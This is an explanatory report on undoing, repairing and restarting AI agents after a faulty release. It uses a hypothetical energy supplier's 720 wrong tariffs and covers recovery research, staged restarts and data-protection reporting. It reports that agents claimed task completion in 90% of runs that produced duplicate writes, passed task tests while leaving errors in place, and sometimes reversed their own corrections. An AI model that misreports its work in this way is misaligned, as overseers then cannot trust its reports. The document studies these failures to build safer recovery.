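Research on agents pays relatively little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. These works focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or removing it, and Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability. The survey covers a selection of research, so commercial products may differ.

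GoEX, a 2024 design for software that runs agents, argued for an undo function, as Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) note in *Atomix*. Researchers have tested versions of this function in several newer systems.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent attempts a repair of up to 20 commands, while the software saves the earlier state of each component the agent changes. The system then calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. If the score has risen, another agent undoes the changes, starting with the latest. The system refuses commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup area instead of deleting it.

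Chen and colleagues tested this on 13 simulated faults with the model GPT-4o. The full system solved nine. It solved three when it retried without first undoing the failed attempt, and two when it had only one attempt. Undoing failed repairs therefore helped much more than retrying alone, though 13 faults is a small sample and newer models may need fewer retries. The system also solved half of the 18 problems in a second benchmark, but that result is weaker evidence because in eight of those problems the simulated fault disappeared when the system restarted the failing component, which may not happen with a real fault.

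STRATUS depends on a score that gets worse when an action does harm. A wrong tariff doesn't set off an alert or break a machine, so STRATUS would have kept all 720 changes at the energy supplier. The method also assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time and that each undo restores the earlier state exactly.

SagaLLM applies sagas to several agents working together. In its main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Each booking has a matching cancellation, and the software records which bookings depend on which. If a booking fails, the software cancels the affected ones and replans that part of the trip. Separate agents check the plan against limits such as a $5,000 budget.

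Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems. In one, a family had to arrange Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7 working alone left the oven unattended and moved dinner to 6:30 pm, although the instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM stores such limits outside the conversation and uses small checking agents to compare each new plan with them. This could help an agent remember what a customer asked for. But changing a dinner plan is much easier than recovering a payment, so the test gives little evidence about compensating actions in real use.

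*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that most closely matches the supplier's needs. It puts a proxy, a server that passes on requests, between the agent and the database. For each change, the proxy uses one transaction to save the rows that the agent is about to alter, make the change and record which rows were added. To undo a series of changes, the proxy works backwards from the latest, restoring the saved rows and deleting the added ones. It rejects any request it can't undo.

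In a test with 50 database tasks, saving and restoring data this way added 3% to the total time. The test did not measure whether agents made fewer mistakes. Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the same data. At the supplier, its undo could overwrite the 60 tariffs that clerks had already corrected, so the supplier would have to add conditional updates like those in its repair program.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, try to catch errors before they spread. Their agent analyses data in cycles of exploring the data, running code and checking the result. Results that pass the check go on to the next cycle, and the software discards the rest, so they don't influence later work.

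Part of the check uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own output to calculate how confident the model is in a piece of code with and without the evidence from its exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may be a guess, and the agent tries again. The full system scored 10.6% higher than the best existing agents on benchmarks of data tasks, a gain in correct answers that would leave fewer errors to undo. But a firm can't safely rely on this check alone, because faulty instructions are also evidence and could make the model more confident in the wrong tariff.

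### Holding effects back

All these systems work only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. No action can unsend an email, and a refund may fail. A firm can avoid part of this problem by delaying the effects of a change until it has checked the change.

Atomix does this for agents' tools. Mohammadi and colleagues divide effects into three classes:

- **Reversible effects**, such as a refundable hotel booking, happen immediately, and the software cancels them if the task fails.
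- **Bufferable effects**, such as changes to local files, wait in a temporary area.
- **Irreversible effects**, such as emails and money transfers, wait until the whole task has succeeded and no earlier task can still change the same data.

They tested the third class with messages that should never be sent because the task behind them had failed or become invalid. They ran each method on 500 such cases, split evenly among five causes.

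| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid messages in a matching test. The saga did badly because it acts only after a message has gone out. The last row of the table shows the effect of misclassification. If a programmer wrongly marks an email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately.

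In a second test, agents handled simulated retail requests while the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, restoring a saved state completed 16, and the other methods, including sagas, completed at most 7%. So Atomix's main advantage over restoring a saved state is in handling messages and other effects that can't be undone.

At the supplier, though, Atomix alone would have delayed the 510 wrong bills but still sent them all. In the tests, there was always a sign that the task was invalid, such as a failed tool, a timeout or outdated data. The wrong tariff changes gave no such sign because they all succeeded. A firm can add its own check before Atomix releases anything, so the supplier could compare the new tariff with the summary that the customer confirmed.

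Even a plain delay helps, because it gives people time to notice a fault. A one-day hold on the bills would have been enough in this case, since someone noticed the problem seven hours after the bill run. Many faults take longer to find, and in the incident reports that Paul and Nandy collected, silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average. If detection times follow an exponential distribution, a simple model of waiting times, people would find 21% of such faults during a one-day hold and 81% during a seven-day hold.

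At 5% interest, collecting a £90 bill a week late costs the supplier about 9p. If each wrong bill adds £60 in costs, as in the earlier example, the delay saves money overall when it stops more than one wrong bill for every 700 or so bills delayed. The same delay would be unacceptable for a new tenant's meter registration or for a refund that a customer needs. The supplier should therefore set a separate delay for each type of effect, based on how much harm waiting does and how hard the effect is to offset.

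Canceling an action before it takes effect is also quick, while refunding 200 customers afterward takes days. In 15 scripted failures, *Cordon* took a median of about four thousandths of a second to cancel the pending changes.

A stricter alternative is to refuse any action that can't be properly undone. Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Blocking such actions raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings but made five of the six worse at retail tasks. In the worst case, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The score measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm the blocks prevented. Still, a firm whose agent refuses every irreversible action will turn away many legitimate requests, so holding those actions for a check seems a better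 default.

It is also safer for the supplier to hold the instruction to bill the customer, and calculate the amount on the day of release, than to hold a finished bill. A finished bill that is held for a week will be out of date if a clerk corrects the tariff in that time.

Problems can still occur during the release. Suppose the supplier is holding both a refund and an email that confirms it. If the email goes first and the refund then fails, the customer has a false confirmation. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software outside the two services can't make both happen together. The supplier can limit the damage by sending the email only after the bank confirms the refund.

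## When is it safe to let the agent repair its errors or resume work?

The energy supplier used staff and a separate program to repair its records and bills. The agent already had the tools to do some of that work, and could have corrected mistakes much sooner, perhaps before bills went out. But the repair would have depended on the same model and instructions that caused the error.

### Letting the agent fix its own mistakes

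*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent respond to its own incidents. A person writes rules in advance, each with a trigger, a check and a remedy. In one rule, the trigger is running code, the check is whether a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and look for other exposed files.

After each tool call, the agent runs the checks in any rules that the call triggered. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and abandons the original task. It then writes a new preventive rule and checks its later plans against that rule before acting. In the file example, the new rule blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

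Xiao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 in three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | All 122 that could be undone |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The code, household and browser agents all had detection rates above 90%. The introduction to *AIR* also reports remediation rates above 95%, but the household agent repaired 94% of its incidents, and the browser agent's rate exceeds 95% only if the three incidents it missed are excluded. Only seven of the code agent's 25 kinds of incident could be undone.

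The system's checks took 7 to 12 seconds on average, and its remedies took 11 to 26 seconds. It raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but it made them take about 1.4 times as long.

In a separate comparison, when the agents had to work out their own remedies instead of using the written ones, the household agent's repair rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. The preventive rules also worked well on familiar problems. When the code agent repeated the same 100 tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to six in the second and none in the third.

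None of these agents edited customer records. Many of the incidents left visible signs, such as coffee poured over a television, whereas a wrong tariff code looks just like a correct one. The supplier could write a check that the new tariff matches the customer's request. A person or a separate program should run it, because on Monday the agent would have applied it under its faulty instructions. A person should also approve any preventive rule, since a broad one, such as a ban on all moves to NIGHT-2, would block correct changes too.

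Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) ran a test closer to the supplier's case in *SecondChance*. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made on their own, including some in telecom customer service, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the situation just after each mistake and let other models continue. A full recovery meant fixing the error, leaving other data intact and finishing the task. In customer-service tasks, the agent also had to follow the firm's policy and tell the customer about the error.

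The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% when it received a repair plan. Some errors had no known fix, and among those that did, it fully recovered in 54% of cases with a plan. Telling most of the other models that there was an error, or even where it was, made almost no difference to how often they recovered.

An agent can also finish the customer's task without fixing its mistake. In AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. In another benchmark, agents with a repair plan corrected an error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

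*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Agents that had already recovered from one error in a task recovered from 57% of later errors, and from 76% of later errors of the same type as the first. These figures may be too high for agents in general, because they cover only agents that had already shown they could recover.

It seems reasonable to let an agent correct a single reversible change when someone other than the agent has identified the error and no other system has used the value. For example, a customer might say in the same chat that she asked for NIGHT-1, not NIGHT-2. The agent can correct the tariff then, and ordinary software can read the stored value back to her. The supplier's 660 wrong tariffs are better left to the repair program, which doesn't rely on the agent's judgement.

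For less routine cases, the agent could suggest several repairs and let a person choose. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people often preferred targeted, practical repairs to comprehensive ones. Ranking an agent's plans by those preferences led to better recoveries.

### When the agent's history and the records disagree

Once staff have repaired a record, the agent's conversation history may be out of date. The history for account 48213 shows a successful change to NIGHT-2, but the database now lists NIGHT-1. Staff might be tempted to delete the mistake from the history, or to rewrite the history so that the agent seems to have made the right change.

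Pakhomov and colleagues tested what such edits do. They took 319 points at which an agent filling in a grid had just saved a wrong value. For each point, they restored the grid exactly, including the wrong value, gave GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 a version of the agent's history, and let that model continue. Only the history varied. They scored the model by the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, that it got right.

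| History given to the model | Squares right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note about the error and the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had set the right value | 44% |

The truthful note and the rewritten history both contained the right value, but the note helped while the rewritten history did harm, probably because it makes the square look finished and the model doesn't go back to it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did worse on squares the edit didn't mention. Most of the truthful note's benefit was on the square it named, so a note about one wrong tariff probably won't prevent others.

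The researchers created the disagreement in this experiment, but it also arises on its own, as in the 393 finished runs where an agent's receipt had confirmed a wrong value.

A second experiment used tasks in AppWorld. The researchers stopped each task just after an agent had written to the database. They then either kept the write or removed it, and separately showed the next model a receipt reporting success or failure. These are the shares of tasks that the model went on to complete:

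| Receipt | Write missing from the database | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the receipt was true. The left-hand column resembles what happens when a firm restores its data but not the agent's memory. The agent still has a receipt for a write that no longer exists, so it may carry on as if the work were done.

Conversely, restoring the agent's memory but not the data may lead the agent to repeat a write that is already there. In tasks where the write added a new row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The agent was told explicitly that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the duplicates. A restored memory that doesn't mention the write might lead to fewer.

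The effect on task completion pointed the same way in all eight models that the researchers tried, and it was statistically clear in six.

Restoring the agent and its surroundings together avoids the disagreement between them, but the agent then loses what it learned from the failure and may repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores both but keeps separate notes on the goal, general facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. The notes leave out the current state, which the agent has to read again.

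On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, the model DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method. It completed 69.4% with only the ability to go back, 70.5% with only notes, and 76.8% with both. The simulation can be restored completely, but restoring a customer's record doesn't take back a bill the customer has already received.

The supplier should therefore close the conversations that contain wrong tariff changes and start new ones. It could add a short note to account 48213 explaining that the agent set NIGHT-2 by mistake on Monday, that staff changed the tariff to NIGHT-1 on Tuesday, and that the agent must read the current tariff before making any change. Staff should keep the original conversation in the log, but the agent doesn't need it.

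### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose the supplier's agent refunds £12 to a customer, and its server crashes before saving the agent's progress. When the server restarts, it loads the last saved state, which doesn't include the refund, so the agent sends the customer another £12.

Recording an action before taking it can also cause errors when the agent resumes. If the server crashes after the agent records a refund but before it sends the money, the restored agent will skip the payment. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on 96 tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources. They caused a failure between the action and the record, then used the agent software's own recovery function. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 tasks when the action came first, and in 93 when the record came first. These figures apply only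 to crashes at exactly that moment, and real crashes will seldom happen then.

The agent can check whether a payment exists before sending it again, but this works only if the first payment is already visible. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports 25,930 trials with simulated services and nine recent models. When the write had succeeded but the reply was lost, the leading models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the write in 0.5% of trials. When the first request was still on its way, their checks found nothing, so they sent another and duplicated the write in 56% of trials.

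Li proves that checking before resending can't guarantee the task is finished without duplicates unless the agent knows the longest possible delay, because a lost request looks the same as a slow one. If the agent resends any request that hasn't gone through after ten minutes, it will duplicate one that takes eleven. In trials with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, even software that waited an hour before checking finished the task without a duplicate only 84% of the time.

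With idempotency keys, the bank ignores a repeated request however late it arrives. When every service in Li's trials accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the second. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) also reports that duplicates after a lost reply fell by 57 percentage points when tools gave each action its own identity.

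Keys don't help if the receiving service ignores them. In Sah and colleagues' tests, recovery stayed at zero for a contract renewal in a customer-management system that didn't support keys.

The supplier also has to decide what creates the key. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code had failed partway through a series of writes, usually in a simulated shop. They estimate that the agent's attempt to continue did harm in about 25% of cases. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, and the rest deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In a small trial, they asked a model to choose its own label for each operation. This didn't noticeably reduce the harm, because the model gave the same operation a new label when it tried again.

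Software could instead make the key from the contents of the request, but two identical requests may both be legitimate. If a customer is due a £20 credit for each of two missed appointments, a key based on her account and the amount would block the second credit. Trofimov and Novikov found that in 30 of the 143 cases they analysed, keys of this kind would have matched writes that the task required.

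A better key for the supplier would combine the account number, the type of action and a reference to its reason, such as the incident or missed appointment. Ordinary software should create and store the key before the agent acts, so that a restarted agent uses the same one. The supplier should also ask its bank how long the bank keeps each key, because a repair may take weeks.

Some services don't accept keys, so the supplier also needs a record of the effects it has released. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, logs an intention before anything leaves the system. After a crash, the supplier could use such a log as follows:

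| What the log shows | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No intention | The agent sent nothing | Start the action |
| An intention that was definitely not sent | The action didn't happen | Cancel the entry and start again |
| An intention that may have been sent | Nobody knows yet | Ask the recipient, or resend with the same key |
| A confirmed result | The action happened | Skip it |

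A missing reply belongs in the third row. If the service offers neither keys nor a reliable way to check, a person has to decide. The log must also stay separate from anything staff might restore to an earlier state, or the restore could erase the evidence of a payment.

Staff can't rely on the agent to report duplicates. In 90% of Li's trials that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

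### Testing the fix on past requests

Before the supplier turns tariff changes back on, it needs evidence that the new instructions work. A good test is to try them on the 3,600 tariff requests that the agent handled between Monday and Tuesday morning, including the 720 it got wrong. While searching for wrong records, staff learned the right response to each request, which is to ask a clarifying question if the request is vague.

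Before testing the new instructions, staff should rerun the faulty ones on a test copy of the database, with every account as it was before the agent changed it. About one request in five should come out wrong, as happened on Monday. If the faulty instructions now give the right tariffs, the test is missing something that caused the fault, such as an outdated price list, and the new instructions could pass without fixing anything.

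The engineers can use half of the 720 failed requests to correct the instructions and keep the other half for the final test. Otherwise they may write instructions that work only for the requests they used. They should also run each failed request several times, since the model's answers may vary. If the agent still gets a request wrong one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of showing the error, while ten runs have a 65% chance of showing it at least once.

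Several tools can replay an agent's work without affecting live systems. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that reruns the work with a new model or new instructions, supplies the same tool replies as before, and compares the new conclusions with the old ones. *Chronicle* (2026) lets an engineer run new code at chosen steps of a recorded incident and replays the other steps from the recording. Its tests correctly distinguished faulty code from fixed code, but they covered only six recorded failures.

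*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) warns that recorded replies stop being valid once an agent takes a new path. For example, if the corrected agent looks up the customer's meter before choosing a tariff, and the faulty one never did, the recording contains no reply to that lookup. A test copy of the database can handle new lookups, as long as the supplier replaces the email and payment services with harmless stand-ins.

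The same source warns that a simulation and the program that grades it may miss the same problems, so a firm should confirm any improvement on a small amount of live work.

### Restarting in stages

The supplier can restore the agent's abilities in stages and set an error limit for each stage in advance. There doesn't seem to be a standard limit for this kind of restart. In this example, the supplier wants to accept an agent that gets 0.5% of tariff changes wrong and reject one that gets 2% wrong.

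| Stage | What the agent can do with tariffs | What the supplier checks | Limit for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Change them in a test copy | All 3,600 past requests | No repeat of Monday's fault, and at most 36 other errors |
| Read-only mode | Answer questions and save requests | 100 live conversations | No false claim that a tariff has changed |
| Approved writes | Make a change after a clerk approves it | 600 proposed changes | At most 6 wrong proposals |
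| 5% of customers | Make changes alone | All 180 changes in a day | At most 3 wrong |
| All customers | Make changes alone | 10 random tariff changes an hour | Pause after 2 wrong in any 60 |

Read-only mode tests what the agent tells real customers, which a replay can't fully do because the people in it can't respond to new questions. If the agent made no false claims in 100 conversations, the supplier could be 95% confident that it makes them in fewer than 3% of conversations.

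The approval stage gives the best estimate of the error rate. An agent with a 0.5% error rate has a 97% chance of passing it, and one with a 2% error rate has about a 5% chance. At three minutes each, 600 approvals take 30 hours of staff time, or ten hours each for three clerks. Clerks can become careless when nearly every proposal is right, so the supplier could mix in 20 deliberately wrong proposals and count how many the clerks catch. The software must block these proposals even if a clerk approves them.

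The trial with 5% of customers is too small to measure a low error rate. An agent that gets 2% wrong would still pass about half the time. The trial's main purpose is to reveal problems that appear only when the agent makes changes on its own, such as repeated requests or clashes with a clerk's edits. Staff should check each change before the 02:00 bill run. The supplier should choose the 5% by account number, so that a customer who contacts it twice gets the same treatment.

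Some errors should stop the restart even if they happen only once. If the agent disconnects a customer or pays the same refund twice, it should return to read-only mode until staff know why. After any failed stage, staff should add the new errors to the replay test and start again from that test.

Once the agent is serving everyone, hourly checks should quickly catch Monday's fault if it returns, because one in five tariff changes would be wrong. The chance of finding two errors is 62% within the first hour and 93% within two hours.

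If the stages take three days, the wait costs £5,400, at 50p for each delayed change. If the fix failed and the hourly checks stopped the agent within two hours, the supplier would lose about £2,400, since Monday's fault costs £1,200 an hour. So for tariff changes, a supplier with a good replay result and reliable hourly checks could reasonably shorten the later stages. This reasoning doesn't apply to actions that are hard to reverse, such as disconnections, where a single error may do serious harm.

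The supplier also needs a plan for the requests that arrived during the stop. After three days, about 10,000 tariff requests will be waiting, even after the approved changes and the 5% trial. Before releasing them, software should remove any that a clerk has already handled and keep only the latest from each customer. Customers whose chosen tariff has since changed in price should be able to confirm or withdraw their request.

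The agent will clear this backlog in about 33 hours at the earlier rate of 300 requests an hour. During that time it will make 450 tariff changes an hour instead of 150, and if the fault returned, it would produce 90 wrong tariffs an hour instead of 30. The supplier should either check 30 changes an hour until the queue is empty or release the requests more slowly, starting with customers whose bills are due soonest. Each request should keep its original idempotency key in case the agent has to stop again.

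## What must the firm tell regulators and customers?

The energy supplier may have to report the wrong tariffs to a regulator before its agent is fully back in service. If the errors count as a personal data breach, the law gives the supplier 72 hours to report them after becoming aware of them. Someone noticed them at 09:00 on Tuesday, so the deadline would be 09:00 on Friday, before a three-day restart is finished.

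The supplier bills in pounds, so we assume it is British. The UK has its own version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the duties below are essentially the same in both.

### Correcting personal data

A customer's tariff is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. Article 5 of the GDPR requires firms to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct errors without delay. This duty applies whether a clerk or an agent made the error, even if nobody complains. Once the supplier knows that a faulty instruction caused one wrong tariff, it can hardly argue that looking for others is unreasonable.

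Article 16 of the GDPR gives customers a right to have wrong data corrected. If a customer asks, the firm must act without undue delay and tell her within one month what it has done, or within three months if the case is complex. She can also ask the firm to stop using the disputed data while it checks whether the data is accurate. Since June 2026, UK firms have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

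If the firm has shared the wrong data, Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the supplier told a debt-collection agency that a customer owed £92, it must now tell the agency that she owes £80. If she asks who received the wrong figure, the supplier has to tell her.

### When a wrong edit is a data breach

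Under the GDPR, a data breach is more than a leak. It means a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. If the agent had emailed a bill to the wrong person, that would clearly be a breach, but it is less clear whether a wrong tariff is one.

The agent's wrong changes are arguably a breach because it altered personal data by accident. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, calls accidental alteration an "integrity breach" in its guidelines. The GDPR also treats protection against accidental damage as part of security.

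A cautious supplier would treat the incident as a breach, though there is an argument against doing so. The definition begins with "a breach of security", and the agent used a valid login to make a kind of change it was allowed to make. If every wrong entry were a breach, every clerk's typing error would be one too. That argument is reasonable for a single wrong tariff, but weaker for 720 that came from one faulty release which none of the supplier's controls caught.

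There are then two tests, based on the risk to the people affected:

- The firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Financial loss counts as a risk.
- The firm must also tell the affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is likely to be high.

The supplier overcharged customers by about £12 on average and had already collected 200 of the payments, which may have pushed some of those customers into an overdraft. The supplier would find it hard to call a risk "unlikely" on those facts, so it should notify the regulator. For most customers, though, a £12 error that the supplier quickly refunds is not a high risk.

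The EDPB says a firm becomes aware of a breach when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The supplier can investigate briefly first, but it shouldn't wait for its full list of 720, because the law lets it send an incomplete report and add details later. It could first report that about 5% of the changes since Monday morning appear to be wrong, that it has stopped tariff changes, and that it is holding Friday's payments. Weekends count towards the 72 hours, so a firm that becomes aware of a breach at 17:00 on a Friday has until 17:00 on Monday.

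A company that runs the agent on the supplier's behalf must tell the supplier about a breach without undue delay. A firm must also keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report.

### Has the EU changed the deadline?

Two EU measures have similar names. The Digital Omnibus on AI is already in force and amends the AI Act. The other, a proposal usually called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR.

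The second one would make reporting easier. The European Commission plans to extend the deadline to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Conventus Law describes the proposed threshold as "high risk", the level at which a firm must already tell the people affected.

| | Law now | Commission's proposal |
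|---|---|---|
| Breaches to report to the regulator | All, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Those likely to cause a high risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Deadline for a breach discovered at 09:00 on Tuesday | 09:00 on Friday | 09:00 on Saturday |

The proposal's higher threshold would matter more than the extra day, because an EU supplier with the same 720 errors should probably report them under current rules but probably wouldn't have to under the proposal.

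None of this is law yet. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted on 3 November that no right or obligation had changed, and *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned on 17 November. The 72-hour rule therefore still applies. A change to the EU's GDPR would not alter the UK's version.

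Where firms send their reports may change too. The Commission wanted one entry point for the whole EU, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that member states prefer one in each country. The EDPB has drafted a common form for breach notifications, and its consultation closed in August, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

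### What the AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An abrupt stop that left customers' house moves half-finished might not meet that standard.

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, which use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A supplier that built its own high-risk agent would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

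Providers also have to report serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition, which covers:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting a serious incident, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A large number of wrong customer records could arguably meet the third part of the definition of a serious incident, which covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU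 law. This matters only if the agent is high-risk.

Most customer-service agents probably aren't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Two of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III come close to an energy supplier's work. One is AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus, excludes from this category systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of systems outside the category, including software that manages trouble tickets and a tool that checks photographs of newly installed meters.

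The other high-risk use is AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Essential Services* says that a system that only supports customers through a credit application, or handles complaints afterwards, is not high-risk. But the law firm William Fry points out that one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. If the supplier let its agent score customers' credit before offering them a tariff, the duties would probably cover everything else the agent does. The Commission consulted on the guidelines until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*.

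This classification depends mainly on a system's purpose, and much less on who relies on it. The supplier's agent registers new tenants for prepayment meters, so a failure could leave someone without heating. But its stated purpose is customer service, so the rules requiring a safe stop probably don't apply to it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. The AI omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. An agent that a private firm puts into service before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

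artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty to report incidents, and the omnibus didn't postpone that article. But it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty seems to apply to few systems before December 2027.

The EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to a supplier that serves only British customers, and the UK has no equivalent law. So for now, data protection law is a much more immediate concern for the supplier than AI law.

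### Finance has to stop fast and stay open

EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms that trade automatically to have a stop function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders at every market they are connected to. The firms must also know which program and which trader or client is responsible for each order, and their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. A stop function would have helped Knight Capital, but only with orders that hadn't yet been filled.

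Other rules limit how long a financial service can be down. UK banks and insurers must set the maximum disruption they could tolerate for each important service, such as payments. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible conditions. Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers to guarantee trades, have a fixed limit instead and must be able to restore critical functions within two hours.

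Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to prepare customers' payments and has set a four-hour limit on disruption to that service. At 10:00 the agent starts sending some payments to the wrong accounts, so the bank stops it. The bank reaches its limit at 14:00, but its engineers need until 16:00 to find the fault. Restarting the agent at 14:00 would send more money to the wrong accounts, but waiting could cause customers to miss rent payments or house purchases.

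Guidance from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority says that a firm should generally not stay within a limit if doing so would break another rule or increase the risk of harm to its customers. The bank should therefore keep the faulty agent off, but it will have to explain why it had no other way to make payments. If clerks can process the most urgent payments by hand, the bank can obey both rules. The energy supplier faced the same trade-off, but in the bank's case a regulator will check the decision.

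The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also has two requirements that can conflict. Financial firms must set a target time for recovering each function, and they must check and reconcile their data during a recovery so that records agree across systems. A bank that restores a database in an hour may need several more hours to complete those checks, so its target time should include them.

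DORA requires firms to report major technology incidents. An incident involving an AI system in financial services requires an additional report under the AI Act only if it involves fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's summary of the Commission's draft guidance. A discriminatory loan decision would be one example.

### What government guidance recommends

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It recommends that organisations have mechanisms for overriding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and make clear who is responsible for using those mechanisms. It also recommends plans for incident response, recovery and telling affected communities about errors. It doesn't specify how quickly a stop should work or when to order one.

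NIST's 2025 guidance on incident response recommends that firms check that backups are intact before using them, and confirm that restored systems work properly before declaring the incident over. The guidance is voluntary for private firms. Because it concerns cybersecurity, it is more useful for restoring a damaged database than for finding customer records that list a valid but wrong tariff.

Governments have begun to publish advice on AI that acts by itself. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries issued voluntary principles for AI in industrial control systems, such as those that run power grids. The principles recommend failsafes that let the AI fail without disrupting critical operations. In January 2026, Singapore issued a voluntary framework for AI agents that advises firms to plan how they will take a malfunctioning agent offline and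 limit the damage it can do.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A customer's contract may require a firm to follow it, and a regulator may ask why a firm ignored well-known advice. The supplier could use NIST's framework as a checklist, but would have to set its own thresholds, such as how many wrong tariffs trigger a stop.

### Preserving evidence before the repair

A repair destroys evidence. Once the supplier has replaced the faulty instructions and corrected the records, it may be unable to show what the agent did, or to prove that a customer's bill was wrong for a different reason. Once it has stopped the writes, it should switch off any automatic deletion and save copies of:

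- the agent's instructions, settings and tool code, with the exact version of the model
- the price list and any other documents that the agent could read on Monday
- the log of all 14,400 changes, since the correct ones may help to explain the wrong ones
- the customers' conversations, including what the agent told them it had done
- the affected records, bills and payment schedules
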